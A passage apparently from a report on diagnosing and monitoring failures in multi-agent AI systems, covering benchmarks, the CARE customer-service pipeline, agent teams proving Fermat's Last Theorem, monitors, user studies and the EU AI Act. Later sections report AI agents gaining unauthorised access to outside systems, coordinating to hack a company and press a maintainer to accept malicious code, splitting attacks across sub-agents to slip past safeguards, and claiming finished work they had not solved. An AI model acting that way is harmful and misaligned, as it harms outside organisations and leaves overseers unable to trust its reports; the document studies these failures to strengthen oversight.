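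There were some exceptions to the averages. On the harder question set with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% and the single agent 41.9%. The single agent reached 45.5% when its prompt encouraged it to consider different interpretations first. Much of its disadvantage may therefore have come from not thinking for long enough.

On 1,175 questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a team of agents that split the work into steps and did them in order correctly answered 72 questions that a single agent got wrong, but missed 124 that the single agent got right. In 23 of those 124 cases, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer.

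Teams did better than a single agent when the input was badly damaged. The single agent was ahead when 30% of the words or word fragments in the context were replaced at random, but the team was clearly better at 70%, perhaps because working in steps helped it filter out the nonsense. Adding irrelevant sentences narrowed the single agent's lead but didn't reverse it. Most developers would do better to clean up such input than to add agents.

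These questions did not involve tools, which are a common reason to build a team. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks that involve tools, using nine models from three companies. In independent teams, agents worked separately and the software joined their results. Centralised teams had an orchestrator, decentralised teams discussed the work among themselves, and hybrid teams combined the two approaches. The table shows average success rates.

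| Task set | Work involved | Single agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) |
| Terminal-Bench | Running commands on a computer | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
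| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

The differences are large only in finance and planning. Choosing the best of four teams after seeing the results overstates how well teams perform, so small leads such as those on WorkBench and Terminal-Bench are weak evidence that teams do better.

The difference between finance and planning makes sense given how the work divides. To assess a merger, one agent can read regulatory news while another studies company filings and a third examines the effect on operations. An orchestrator then combines their findings. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place and crafts the wall. A team assigned the recipe and the inventory to separate agents, although neither job needed its own agent, and used much of its budget on messages.

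Kim and colleagues suggest that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The results on WorkBench don't fit this rule, and neither do the tiny gains on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent was well below the threshold. Whether a task divides into independent parts seems to be a better guide to whether more agents will help. Their statistical model picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, but it explained only 37% of the variation in success rates on held-out data.

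The researchers also report that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent, even though both had the same maximum number of reasoning rounds. The extra tokens could have inflated the finance gain, but they can't explain why teams did so much worse at planning.

Finding security flaws in software is also a task that agents can divide well. Anthropic gave 45 agents running on Mythos Preview a shared forum and asked them to search 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned a part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens. The group used about 100,000 tokens per flaw, while the independent agents used about 310,000.

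But about half of the flaws the group found were outside the core code, where the independent agents had no instructions to look. When Anthropic counted only flaws in the core code, the two methods cost about the same per flaw. Much of the group's advantage therefore came from its freedom to choose where to search. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so a developer with enough money could benefit from running both.

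### Structure or model strength

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone will not be enough to prevent the failures they catalogued. Current models offer a partial test.

Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. The agents shared a forum and a code repository, and proposed changes through pull requests, which had to be merged to become part of the game. Some groups were told only to form teams and cooperate. Others also had a list of roles to fill, or a "CEO" agent that gave out assignments.

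These structural differences had little effect, but the choice of model had a large one. In groups of 80, agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but merged few of them, often because the requests conflicted. The share they merged also fell steeply as groups grew. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, but mainly by avoiding each other's files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial work on shared files.

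Every group made a bad game, even when its code was merged. The interfaces were hard to understand, and the games ran at speeds unsuited to people. Neither the newer models nor the added structure fixed these problems. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) points out that researchers have rarely studied team size, coordination overhead and performance together in software development.

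Stronger models also did better in other experiments. Using the same forum arrangement to look for security flaws, Mythos Preview agents produced 266 finds and Opus 4.8 agents produced 41, although the two groups may not have used the same number of tokens. Kim and colleagues found that more capable models did better on average across all the arrangements they tested.

The hidden-information votes are the best support for the conjecture. Most of the models could solve the problem alone but failed badly in groups, so ability at the task did not guarantee coordination. Mythos 5 closed most of the gap between solo and group performance, but its groups still made the wrong choice about 15% of the time. Anthropic concludes that "Coordination doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence", but its results are more mixed, since newer models often coordinated better, though unevenly.

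No model in these tests eliminated group failures, so the conjecture literally holds so far. But that doesn't mean structure matters more than the model. The redesigns with measured benefits brought modest or uncertain gains, and assigning roles made little or no difference in two other experiments. Stronger models have brought some much larger improvements.

Using fewer agents is often the simplest remedy. A single agent avoids the voting problem completely if it can access all the facts and use them well. Better models should make this possible for more tasks. Tran and Kiela found that a single agent stayed level with or slightly ahead of a team when they tested stronger Gemini models, even with no limit on thinking. But the equal-budget comparisons used tasks that one agent could reasonably attempt alone, so they provide little evidence about projects that need hundreds of agents to finish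 in a few days.

The conjecture could be tested directly by rerunning ChatDev's 32 tasks with a current model, using the original team, the redesigned teams and a single agent with the same token budget. If the original team now completed nearly all the tasks, a better model would have been enough to fix that system. If the redesigned teams still did clearly better, structure would matter even with a strong model. If the single agent matched all the teams, the developer could replace the team with it instead of continuing to debug.

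## Reports from deployed systems and large agent teams

Most of the experiments described so far used tasks with known answers, so researchers could tell which runs had failed. A company whose agents serve customers usually doesn't have known answers to check against, so it has to find the failures before it can attribute them.

### How CARE confirms a failure

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent at Keeta, a food-delivery service in seven regions. The agent looks up orders, issues refunds and passes some customers to human staff. It is a single agent with tools, but as in a team, its failures can start in several places, such as the model, the written procedure it follows or a tool. Keeta wanted to replace GPT-5.4 with its own smaller model, CARE-31B, and used each version's failures to train the next.

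An external language model, not CARE-31B, looks for these failures in four stages:

1. It screens finished conversations and ranks them by how much evidence of a fault they contain. An unhappy customer can raise a conversation's rank but isn't enough to establish a fault.
2. The system selects some conversations for closer analysis. It takes the most suspicious ones, some borderline ones, and some that look harmless or unusual, which gives it a chance to find new kinds of failure.
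3. An analyst model records what the customer wanted, what the agent did or promised, and whether that broke a rule. It has to link each conclusion to evidence in the trace.
4. A separate reviewer model challenges this record. The failure counts as confirmed only if the reviewer agrees, the evidence is complete, and one particular turn went wrong.

The judging models are not given the agent's version or the conversation's earlier quality score, because either could bias them. If they can't confirm a failure, the case is recorded as expected behaviour, inconclusive, or a failed inspection. The rule about one particular turn may exclude failures that build up over a conversation.

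In one confirmed case, a customer had paid for desserts but the order was never confirmed. The agent looked up an order from a different restaurant, delivered three days earlier, and reported on that. When the customer corrected it, the agent acknowledged the correction but then showed a card for the same old order, which the customer clicked to confirm. The conversation ended with a transfer to human staff, and nobody had checked the dessert order.

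The reviewer judged the agent's behaviour correct in another conversation that looked just as bad. A frustrated customer never learned the status of a refund and saw a card for the wrong restaurant. But the lookup tool had returned no order number, and the procedure then allows only one reply, asking the customer to pick the order. A method that treated frustration as proof of failure would have wrongly counted this conversation as a failure.

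### Changing one part at a time

The dessert case shows why confirming a failure isn't enough to determine what to fix. The agent kept going back to the old order, but the tool that identifies the current order also supplied the old order's number three times.

Where feasible, CARE separates such causes by replaying the case while independently varying the model, the written procedure and prompt, and the tools and connecting software. In the dessert case, a developer could make the tool return the right order number. If the agent then handled the complaint properly, the tool would need fixing. A developer could also keep the wrong number and try a different model. If that model noticed the mismatch and asked the customer to choose again, CARE-31B would need training to do the same. Both could be true, and CARE allows a case to have several causes. Jiang and colleagues don't report what caused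 this failure.

Each cause leads to a different repair:

| Cause | Evidence for it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The error recurs with the same context and working tools | Train the model on a corrected decision |
| Written procedure or prompt | The text is wrong, ambiguous or inconsistent | Revise the text |
| Tools or connecting software | A call has the wrong format or goes to the wrong place | Repair the software |
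| Inspection | The evidence doesn't support the verdict, or reviewers disagree | Recalibrate the judge and discard the verdict |
| Infrastructure | A timeout, a missing file or a failed write | Restore the service and record no verdict on quality |

If the cause remains unclear, CARE labels it "unknown" and holds the case. The Who&When rule that annotators must always name an agent would do more harm here, because CARE's verdicts become training data. If the tool caused the dessert failure and CARE attributed it to the model, training might teach the model to distrust order numbers and question customers unnecessarily. The tool would stay broken, and its fault would be harder to notice. However, failures labeled "unknown" go unrepaired, and they may include many where two parts interact.

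When CARE attributes a failure to the model, it goes back to the earliest wrong decision, and another model writes the smallest acceptable correction. If the earliest defect was in a tool, CARE sends the case for software repair even if the model made mistakes later.

The correction can use only what the agent knew at that point. Suppose a tool reported that the courier hadn't picked up an order, and the agent told the customer that the restaurant was still preparing it. The correction can remove the claim about the restaurant but can't replace it with something investigators learned later. It also has to follow the procedure in force at the time, even if Keeta has since changed it.

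### What CARE achieved

Keeta put CARE-31B through five rounds of this process. The first two rows of the table come from 559 simulated conversations, in which software tracks whether the agent issued a refund or only said it had. The last row shows the difference in the share of real customers' ratings that were four or five stars.

| Measure | CARE-31B at first | After five rounds | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
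| Simulated tasks completed | 93.0% | 94.1% | 96.8% |
| Simulated conversations with a confirmed failure | 6.42% | 1.97% | 4.60% |
| Satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 | −4.57 points | +1.73 points | – |

Replacing GPT-5.4 completely would also cut the cost per service order by 70.5%, and the median reply came 27.7% sooner.

The satisfaction figures are the most convincing because both models served customers during the same periods. The final lead of 1.73 points could easily be chance (p = 0.47), so the result supports only parity. The drop in confirmed failures is harder to interpret because the same inspection procedure was used to select the training failures and measure the improvement, so the model may partly have learned what the inspectors look for. After the first round, confirmed failures fell to 4.35%, but satisfaction slipped to 8.02 points behind GPT-5.4, based on few ratings.

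In the last round, the number of conversations with confirmed failures fell from 23 to 11, but the number of tasks the model completed also fell, from 532 to 526. The new version passed the release rule because the rule averages the two measures.

A release rule that counted only confirmed failures would have been a mistake, because a model can avoid failures by handing work to people. One alternative training method produced a model with a 1.88% failure rate that did this in the first turn of conversations and completed only 15.1% of the tasks.

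CARE's results don't show how much attribution contributed. Jiang and colleagues don't report how accurate the attribution was, and they didn't train a comparison version on all confirmed failures regardless of cause. Engineers also changed the surrounding software between versions, so the improvement over time isn't due to the model alone.

### Ruling out the evaluator and the environment

CARE's list of causes includes the inspection itself and the infrastructure, and there is good reason to check these before looking for an agent's mistake. Jarmak treats evaluation and operation as a chain in which a fault in the task, the environment or the checking can invalidate every later conclusion.

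An evaluator can fail because it didn't run properly, because it ran on the wrong version of the work, or because it can't tell good work from bad even when it runs correctly. Suppose a coding agent fixes a bug, but the test fails because it ran on a copy of the program from before the fix. Someone reading the trace could spend an hour looking for an error that the agent never made. Jarmak proposes tying each verdict to the version of the work, the version of the evaluator and the environment in which it ran.

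Agreement between evaluators is weak evidence that they are accurate, since two graders that pass everything agree 100% of the time. An agent reporting that it has finished is also weak evidence that it solved the task. In a set of 1,750 runs that Jarmak cites, one model submitted work in all of its runs, but an external check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them.

A developer can catch many of these problems with little effort by giving the evaluator one answer known to be right and one known to be wrong, then rerunning the failed task in a fresh environment. If the evaluator rejects the right answer, there may be no agent error to trace.

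### Two agent teams and Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem includes a clear case of an environment fault. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Two teams of agents have written proofs of it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Dozens of agents wrote the first proof over 11 days in August 2026, after several failed attempts. Anthropic reports that in those attempts, the agents made some early progress but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. To fix this, the team moved to Prove2Me, a platform with a shared graph that links each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. Agents could use the graph to see what to prove next. Each proof had its own file, which let many agents work without editing the same one.

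Martin describes the second team, which had 1,000 agents and worked without Prove2Me or a researcher's direction. In preliminary tests, the agents shared one machine, and more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to be stopped or restarted because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. The engineers then gave each agent its own lightweight virtual machine.

After that change, agents on separate machines had no common place to track the work, so the engineers added a shared database where agents claimed tasks, left notes and recorded what they had finished. They chose a standard SQL database partly because it can handle many agents writing at once. Completed proofs went to a shared code repository, where a grader checked them.

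The second team finished its proof using a database instead of Prove2Me, the platform that had rescued the first team. It used a third as many output tokens as the first team, and its proof was one-seventh as long. These differences don't show that a database works better than Prove2Me, because the second team also ran on a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, and 47 lemmas already proved in the first project.

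The engineers also used safety controls to guard against harmful actions, separate from Lean and the grader, which check the mathematics. The agents had no internet access and could reach only the model, the code repository and the database, through a gateway. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and another monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards.

### Why a checked proof is easier to debug than office work

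The first proof used 29,511 theorems. If the agents had a 99.99% chance of proving each one correctly and nothing checked their work, the chance that all were correct would be about 5%. Lean removes most of this problem because it rejects an invalid proof immediately and shows where checking failed, so agents don't unknowingly build on the error.

Most office work has no such check. In the mall example, the program ran without errors but answered the wrong question. In the dessert case, it took 18.5 minutes of inspection to confirm that anything had gone wrong, and the cause was still unknown.

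Some other technical work has a clear test. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler. Part of the test was whether the compiler could build Linux, and it could. In its advice on long scientific projects, Anthropic says that they depend on the agent being able to tell whether it is making progress, perhaps by comparing its results with an existing program's. Such a comparison is much harder to supply for a market summary or a reply to a complaint.

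Lean checks whether a proof establishes a statement, not whether the statement is worth trying to prove. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the first team's agents usually checked each other's statements before starting work on them. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first agent had only argued about. Lean would never have accepted a proof of that lemma, but agents could have wasted a lot of time looking for one.

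The platform also checked theorems one at a time, assuming that the smaller statements each one depended on were true. So after it marked the whole theorem as proved, the team recompiled everything from source and checked that the proof contained no circular reasoning or extra assumptions.

Outsiders can repeat these checks because the proof is public, but they can't do the same for Keeta's customer conversations. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a separate effort to formalise the theorem, compiled the code himself and ran the standard checking tool, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

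The account of how the agents worked is harder to verify than the proof. Claude chose most of the published excerpts of its own reasoning, so they show that agents caught some false statements, but we can't tell from them how often this happened.

### Monitoring agents while they work

CARE examines conversations only after they finish, when the customer may already have received a wrong answer. Monitoring during a run can raise an alarm in time to stop the run.

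Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025), in *LumiMAS*, built such a monitor for teams of agents and tested it on seven applications. It has three layers:

- **Logging** records a trace of each run, with details such as duration and token use.
- **Anomaly detection** uses small neural networks that learn to compress and reconstruct the logs of normal runs. If they reconstruct a new log badly, the run is unlike those they learned from. One network looks at how the agents ran, another at the meaning of what they wrote, and a third combines the two.
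- **Explanation** uses one language-model agent to classify the anomaly and another to find the agent that introduced it. The classifier can also label a run harmless, which cancels a false alarm.

Running a language model only after an alarm keeps monitoring fast and cheap. This approach suits failures that change a team's behaviour. For example, a monitor trained on normal traffic would probably have raised an alarm when the agents in Anthropic's queue experiment began sending 30 requests a second.

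The mall run is a much harder case because nothing in it looked unusual. If the Orchestrator never compares answers with the original question, a run without that comparison is normal. Solomon and colleagues say that LumiMAS does not focus on missing or incorrect checks and may detect them only indirectly, through changes in signals such as token use.

False alarms are another practical problem. Suppose 100 of a company's 10,000 daily runs go wrong. A monitor that catches 80% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones would raise 80 true alarms and 495 false ones. Only about one alarm in seven would be real, so the step that filters out harmless runs is very important.

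### From an incident to a change

A complete incident report would trace a failure to a tested cause, describe the change that followed, and show that the change worked. Each of the reports above does only part of this. The dessert case documents the failure in detail but not the repair. The first Fermat project describes a failure, a redesign and a success, but nobody tested the cause separately. Prove2Me also made Lean's checking faster and existing theorems easier to find, so the shared graph may not be the only reason for the success.

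Cursor, which makes a coding tool, gives a similar account of agents working on a shared codebase. Without structure, the agents avoided large tasks and made small, safe changes. The engineers gave them a tool for waiting on each other's work, but the agents rarely used it. A new way of handling simultaneous edits reduced overhead but didn't end the confusion. The engineers then separated the roles, so that a planner set out the approach and an executor led the work. Attributing failures to an agent and step would probably have missed the agents' avoidance of large tasks, because each small change could be correct. The account is more useful because it includes failed attempts, which companies have little incentive to publish.

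These are problems that developers met while building their systems. Harm to outsiders has drawn more attention. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, writes that three of the most prominent AI safety incidents of the past year involved several agents:

- A group of OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company.
- Anthropic agents coordinated while pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.
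- A hacking group divided an attack among sub-agents to get past safeguards.

Anderson concludes that safety properties of individual agents often do not carry over to the group. In the third incident, for example, a sub-agent given a small, innocent-looking part of the attack might not trigger any safeguard, so a developer who examined the agents one by one could conclude that each one was safe.

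Anderson's post is an analysis by the Cooperative AI Foundation, not an investigation by the companies that ran the agents. It helps identify risks, but the traces and later test results would be much better evidence of what caused each incident and whether a particular change would prevent another.

### Failures that nobody counts

All these reports start with a failure that someone noticed. A wrong answer that looks right may trigger no complaint or alarm, and the user may never find out.

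CARE's failure rate is the number of confirmed failures divided by the number of conversations in the set, including those that nobody examined closely and those where the inspection was inconclusive. Jiang and colleagues therefore call it a lower bound, which holds as long as the confirmed failures are real.

A developer can estimate how many failures a screening model missed by inspecting a random sample of the conversations it didn't flag. Suppose the model flags 500 of 10,000 conversations and inspectors confirm 150 failures among them, for a reported failure rate of 1.5%. The inspectors then examine 300 of the other 9,500 at random and find six failures, or 2%. That suggests about 190 more failures among the unflagged conversations, for a true rate of about 3.4%. Because the sample is small, the number missed could plausibly be from 70 to 410, but even 70 would raise the reported rate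 by almost half.

CARE examines some conversations that its screening model classifies as low-risk, but it uses them to find new kinds of failure, not to correct the reported failure rate. Taking a random sample of conversations after each change would help show whether a falling rate means fewer failures or a screening model that misses more of them.

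## User studies, surveys and rules on human oversight

After a company finds a failure, someone usually has to decide what to change and how much to rely on the agents afterwards. Researchers have observed people doing this only in small studies. One of these studies tested AGDebugger, the editing tool that *DoVer* adapted for its replays.

### Eight people try to rescue a failed run

In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) first interviewed five Microsoft developers who had built agent teams. The developers saved every message to one long text file and read it after the run. They had to restart the whole run to test a change.

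AGDebugger saves each agent's state before every message. A user can go back to any message, rewrite it and let the agents continue from there. A chart shows where each new attempt branches off.

The study used two GAIA questions that Magentic-One consistently got wrong. One asked how many at-bats the New York Yankee with the most walks in 1977 had that season. The agents exchanged 71 messages on this question before giving a wrong answer, and 90 on the other.

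In the first part, six people looked for the errors in both runs. Each used AGDebugger for one run and a reduced version, with no editing and no chart, for the other. They had 15 minutes per run and spent about ten of them reading before they tried an edit. Five of the six preferred the full tool, mostly because they could edit messages, but participants described the errors equally well with either version. Six people are too few to rule out an effect on diagnosis.

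In the second part, eight other people received a list of these errors and had 30 minutes to steer one of the runs to the right answer. All had worked with language models, but two had never built an agent. They made 24 edits, 14 of which made an instruction more specific, for example by telling the WebSurfer to sort the table by walks and read the first row. The rest simplified an instruction or changed the plan.

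Only two of the eight participants got the right answer. One told the agents to write code instead of searching the web, and the other told them to sort the table first. Both edited messages near the start of the run. Epperson and colleagues suggest that late edits have less influence because the agents have already read so much else, which is plausible but hard to establish from two successes.

Some of the others got stuck because they didn't know what the agents could do. The WebSurfer handles one action per instruction, so a request to visit three websites failed. People also couldn't tell whether an edit had worked, because the agents sometimes ignored edits and their output varied even without them. One participant eventually wrote to the agents in capital letters.

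No participant changed an agent's prompt or model, although the tool allowed it. Epperson and colleagues think the participants were afraid of breaking something they didn't understand. In all 24 edits, participants were therefore trying to save the current run, so the study has no evidence about fixing the agents themselves. Someone who has maintained a team of agents for months would probably be more willing to change it than someone who first saw it half an hour ago.

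### Showing programmers the faulty line

Most participants in the second part failed even though they knew what had gone wrong. An older experiment on conventional software tested whether it helps to know where the bug is. In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), Parnin and Orso gave graduate students two programs, each with one bug, and 30 minutes per bug. One bug made the square block in a version of Tetris rise when the player rotated it. The other, which was harder, was in a library that reads XML files.

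The main experiment had 24 students. For one of the two bugs, each student used a tool that ranked the program's lines by how suspicious they were. The tool used spectrum analysis, which FAMAS later applied to agents.

| Average time to finish | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris, all students | 12 min 42 s | 14 min 14 s |
| Tetris, strongest students | 8 min 51 s | 14 min 28 s |
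| XML library | 20 min 16 s | 22 min 30 s |

Only the middle difference is statistically significant. It comes from ten students whom Parnin and Orso classed as strong because they finished both tasks, so it's weak evidence that experts benefit.

In a follow-up with ten more students, the researchers moved the faulty XML line from 83rd to 16th in the ranking for half of them. Those students took slightly longer than the rest, but with five people in each group, only a very large benefit would have shown up.

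The most useful finding is that nine of the ten students who clicked on the faulty line in the main experiment kept using the tool, inspecting lines for another ten minutes on average. Some may have wanted to confirm a suspicion, but Parnin and Orso reasonably conclude that seeing the faulty line is often not enough to understand the fault.

One observation favours the tool. Several students without it changed the rotation code so that the block no longer rose, but did not correct the wrong setting that caused the problem. None of the students with the tool did this.

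### From program lines to agents' messages

In agent traces too, developers can almost certainly see a fault without understanding it. When Smytzek and colleagues gave coding agents only the locations from a correct diagnosis, the agents got about a tenth of the full diagnosis's benefit. A developer who reads "Orchestrator, step 4" has the same problem, and needs to know which words the instruction left out and what the Coder did as a result to act on it.

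Developers debugging multi-agent systems will probably also be as impatient as the students were. Several students gave up on the ranked list for the XML bug because too many of the lines were irrelevant. Attribution methods still identify the wrong step in nearly half of short traces and most long ones, so developers may abandon them too.

Some of the students' complaints don't apply to agent traces. The students wanted to see the values that the program had computed, and a trace already shows the messages and tool results. They also wanted explanations, which the tool couldn't give but a language model always can. Explanations could make matters worse when the model is wrong, because a busy developer who hasn't read the trace may believe a fluent paragraph blaming the Orchestrator. A developer given only a line number is more likely to check it.

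The biggest difference is that the faulty line in the Tetris code persists between runs, while a faulty message belongs to one run. The Tetris block rises every time, so a student can edit the line and see at once whether the edit worked. Adding "relative to the rent" to the message only works around the fault, much like the students' patch to the rotation code, and testing a lasting repair takes many runs.

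### How companies check their agents

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Of the 306 survey responses, 86 were about systems in use or on trial with real users.

These systems had little freedom. In 68% of them, the agent took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and in 47% it took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had set the order of work in advance. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sealed environment where automatic tests checked the results.

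People also did most of the checking:

| How teams check results | Share of 31 systems |
|---|---|
| A person checks the output | 74% |
| A language model judges it | 52% |
| A program applies fixed rules | 42% |

Many teams combined methods. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also had people review its work. In some teams, the judge sent answers it was unsure about to experts, who also checked a random sample of the answers it was confident about.

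The percentages are rough, and Pan and colleagues advise against treating them as fixed estimates. With 31 systems, the true share with human checking could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 87%, and the researchers found many respondents through their own contacts and events. The figures also predate the teams of 1,000 agents that now work for more than a day, for which pausing every ten steps would be impractical.

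People usually check a system's answer rather than its trace. For example, an engineer approves a proposed server change, or a doctor's office reads a draft insurance request. This catches answers that look wrong, but a person who sees only "bookshop" would have to redo the mall question to notice the mistake.

Reading traces instead takes more time than most companies have. At the pace of the Who&When experts, a company with 10,000 runs a day and a 1% failure rate would spend 45 hours a day reading traces of failed runs, not counting the time for repairs.

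Software can help people choose what to review. Pitre and colleagues trained a small model on 304 agent debates to predict whether the group would go wrong in the next round, for example by agreeing too early. The model used only changes in the agents' answers and confidence, not what they wrote, and caught nearly all such errors. People could use such warnings to decide when to step in, provided false alarms are rare enough that they don't start ignoring the warnings.

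### When a diagnosis justifies more trust

Suppose an attribution method attributes the old castle prices to the searcher, when the cause is the out-of-date price file. A developer adds a line to the searcher's prompt telling it to be careful about dates, closes the case, and reports that the company has found and fixed the cause. Managers then trust the system more, even though the price file is still out of date.

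A record that others can check makes this less likely. It would contain the trace with each agent's exact input, the reason for the verdict, and the results of any replay. Someone else could then see that the searcher had copied the file correctly. Finding a mistake in the trace isn't enough, since most of the successful debates that Pitre and colleagues examined also contained mistakes.

The repair also needs a named owner who can change the component and has to answer for the result. Jarmak argues that organisations should assign responsibility only where someone has control. The person in charge of the searcher's prompt can't update the price file, so holding them responsible for wrong prices would achieve nothing.

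To tell whether the repair worked, the company has to count how often the same failure comes back, because neither the record nor the owner shows whether it did. Suppose old prices spoiled 12 of 1,000 runs before a repair and 5 of 1,000 comparable runs after it. Even if the repair had done nothing, chance would produce a fall at least that large about 7% of the time.

Even a clear fall in how often a failure occurs can be misleading, because developers tend to work on whatever went wrong most often last month. Some of those failures were unusually frequent by chance and would have become rarer anyway. A company can allow for this by using one month's runs to choose which failure to fix and a different month's runs to measure the "before" rate. It also has to search for the failure equally hard before and after the fix.

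### An outside review of a company's monitoring

Monitoring can create unjustified trust in much the same way. A company that records and scans everything its agents do may seem to have them under control, even if the scans would miss a serious problem.

A scan of transcripts can miss incidents, as Anthropic found in 2026. In July, the company disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by using agents to search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

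According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Finding the four known incidents again is a useful check, but a weak scan could pass it by luck. A scan that catches only half of all incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. The four were also alike, since one outside partner had built all the tests involved. In each, the model had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Diagnosing only the model's behaviour would have left that mistake in place.

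METR has also judged Anthropic's monitoring more broadly. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, covers two kinds of safeguard on the company's own use of its models. Some monitoring happens after the fact, while other measures, such as sandboxes and code reviews, can block an action. Jarmak makes a similar distinction between a review that only records an objection and a gate that stops the work.

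In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the report's claim that the risk of catastrophe from models acting against their developers' intentions was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

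The METR reviewers read an internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders who relied on the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. The reason for the low rating would also no longer hold for more capable models, even if the monitoring stayed the same.

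This was a light review in which Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the report and didn't inspect the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the conclusions stayed the same. Anthropic supplied extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later. METR also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the review's findings depended on the removed material.

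Better access solves only part of the problem. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. A reviewer can check a claim like "Our monitor caught 46 of the 50 failures that we planted last month", but can't test "We monitor our agents closely". A developer could make the same kind of checkable claim about an attribution method.

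Safeguards can also fail for a long time without anyone noticing. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to guard against chemical and biological misuse.

### What the law and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets legal duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. The Act treats a team of agents like any other AI system, with duties for the provider that develops it and the deployer that uses it. A team of agents that looks up ticket prices would normally not be high-risk.

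| Subject | What the Act requires for high-risk systems | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | The system records events automatically, and companies generally keep the logs for at least six months | Whether the logs include each agent's exact input |
| Human oversight | Trained people with the authority to act can understand the system's limits, override it and stop it | How often they look, and whether they read traces |
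| Incident reports | The provider reports serious incidents within 15 days at most, and sooner in the gravest cases | Ordinary wrong answers and near misses |
| Causes | The provider investigates serious incidents, and the causes of any risk it discovers to health, safety or basic rights | How to establish the cause |
| Fixes | The provider takes corrective action, and tests the system before putting it on the market | Whether a test must show that the fix prevents the same failure |

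The Act requires providers to look for causes in serious cases, but a log that complies with it could still contain too little detail to reveal those causes. Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests that hiding the agents' inputs makes the faulty step considerably harder to identify.

Under one provision, a provider must inform the authorities after a serious incident before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Rewriting a prompt within the hour would be good practice after most failures, but after a serious incident it could break this rule. Saving a complete copy of the old version first would protect the evidence, but the provider would still have to inform the authorities.

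Under the Act's original text, most of these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies should check the current text before relying on these dates.

Official guidance on teams of agents is at an earlier stage. The Australian government's industry department supported *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a report by the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, on teams that a single organisation controls. In it, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues write that this field has no established standards. They advise organisations to test in stages, starting with simulations and exposing real users only gradually, and to compare several kinds of evidence, because no single test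 is reliable enough.

The advice is voluntary and covers how to identify and analyse risks. Reid and colleagues leave the treatment of those risks to each organisation because, they say, it depends too much on how the agents are used. An organisation could therefore follow all of their advice without having to show that a repair had worked.
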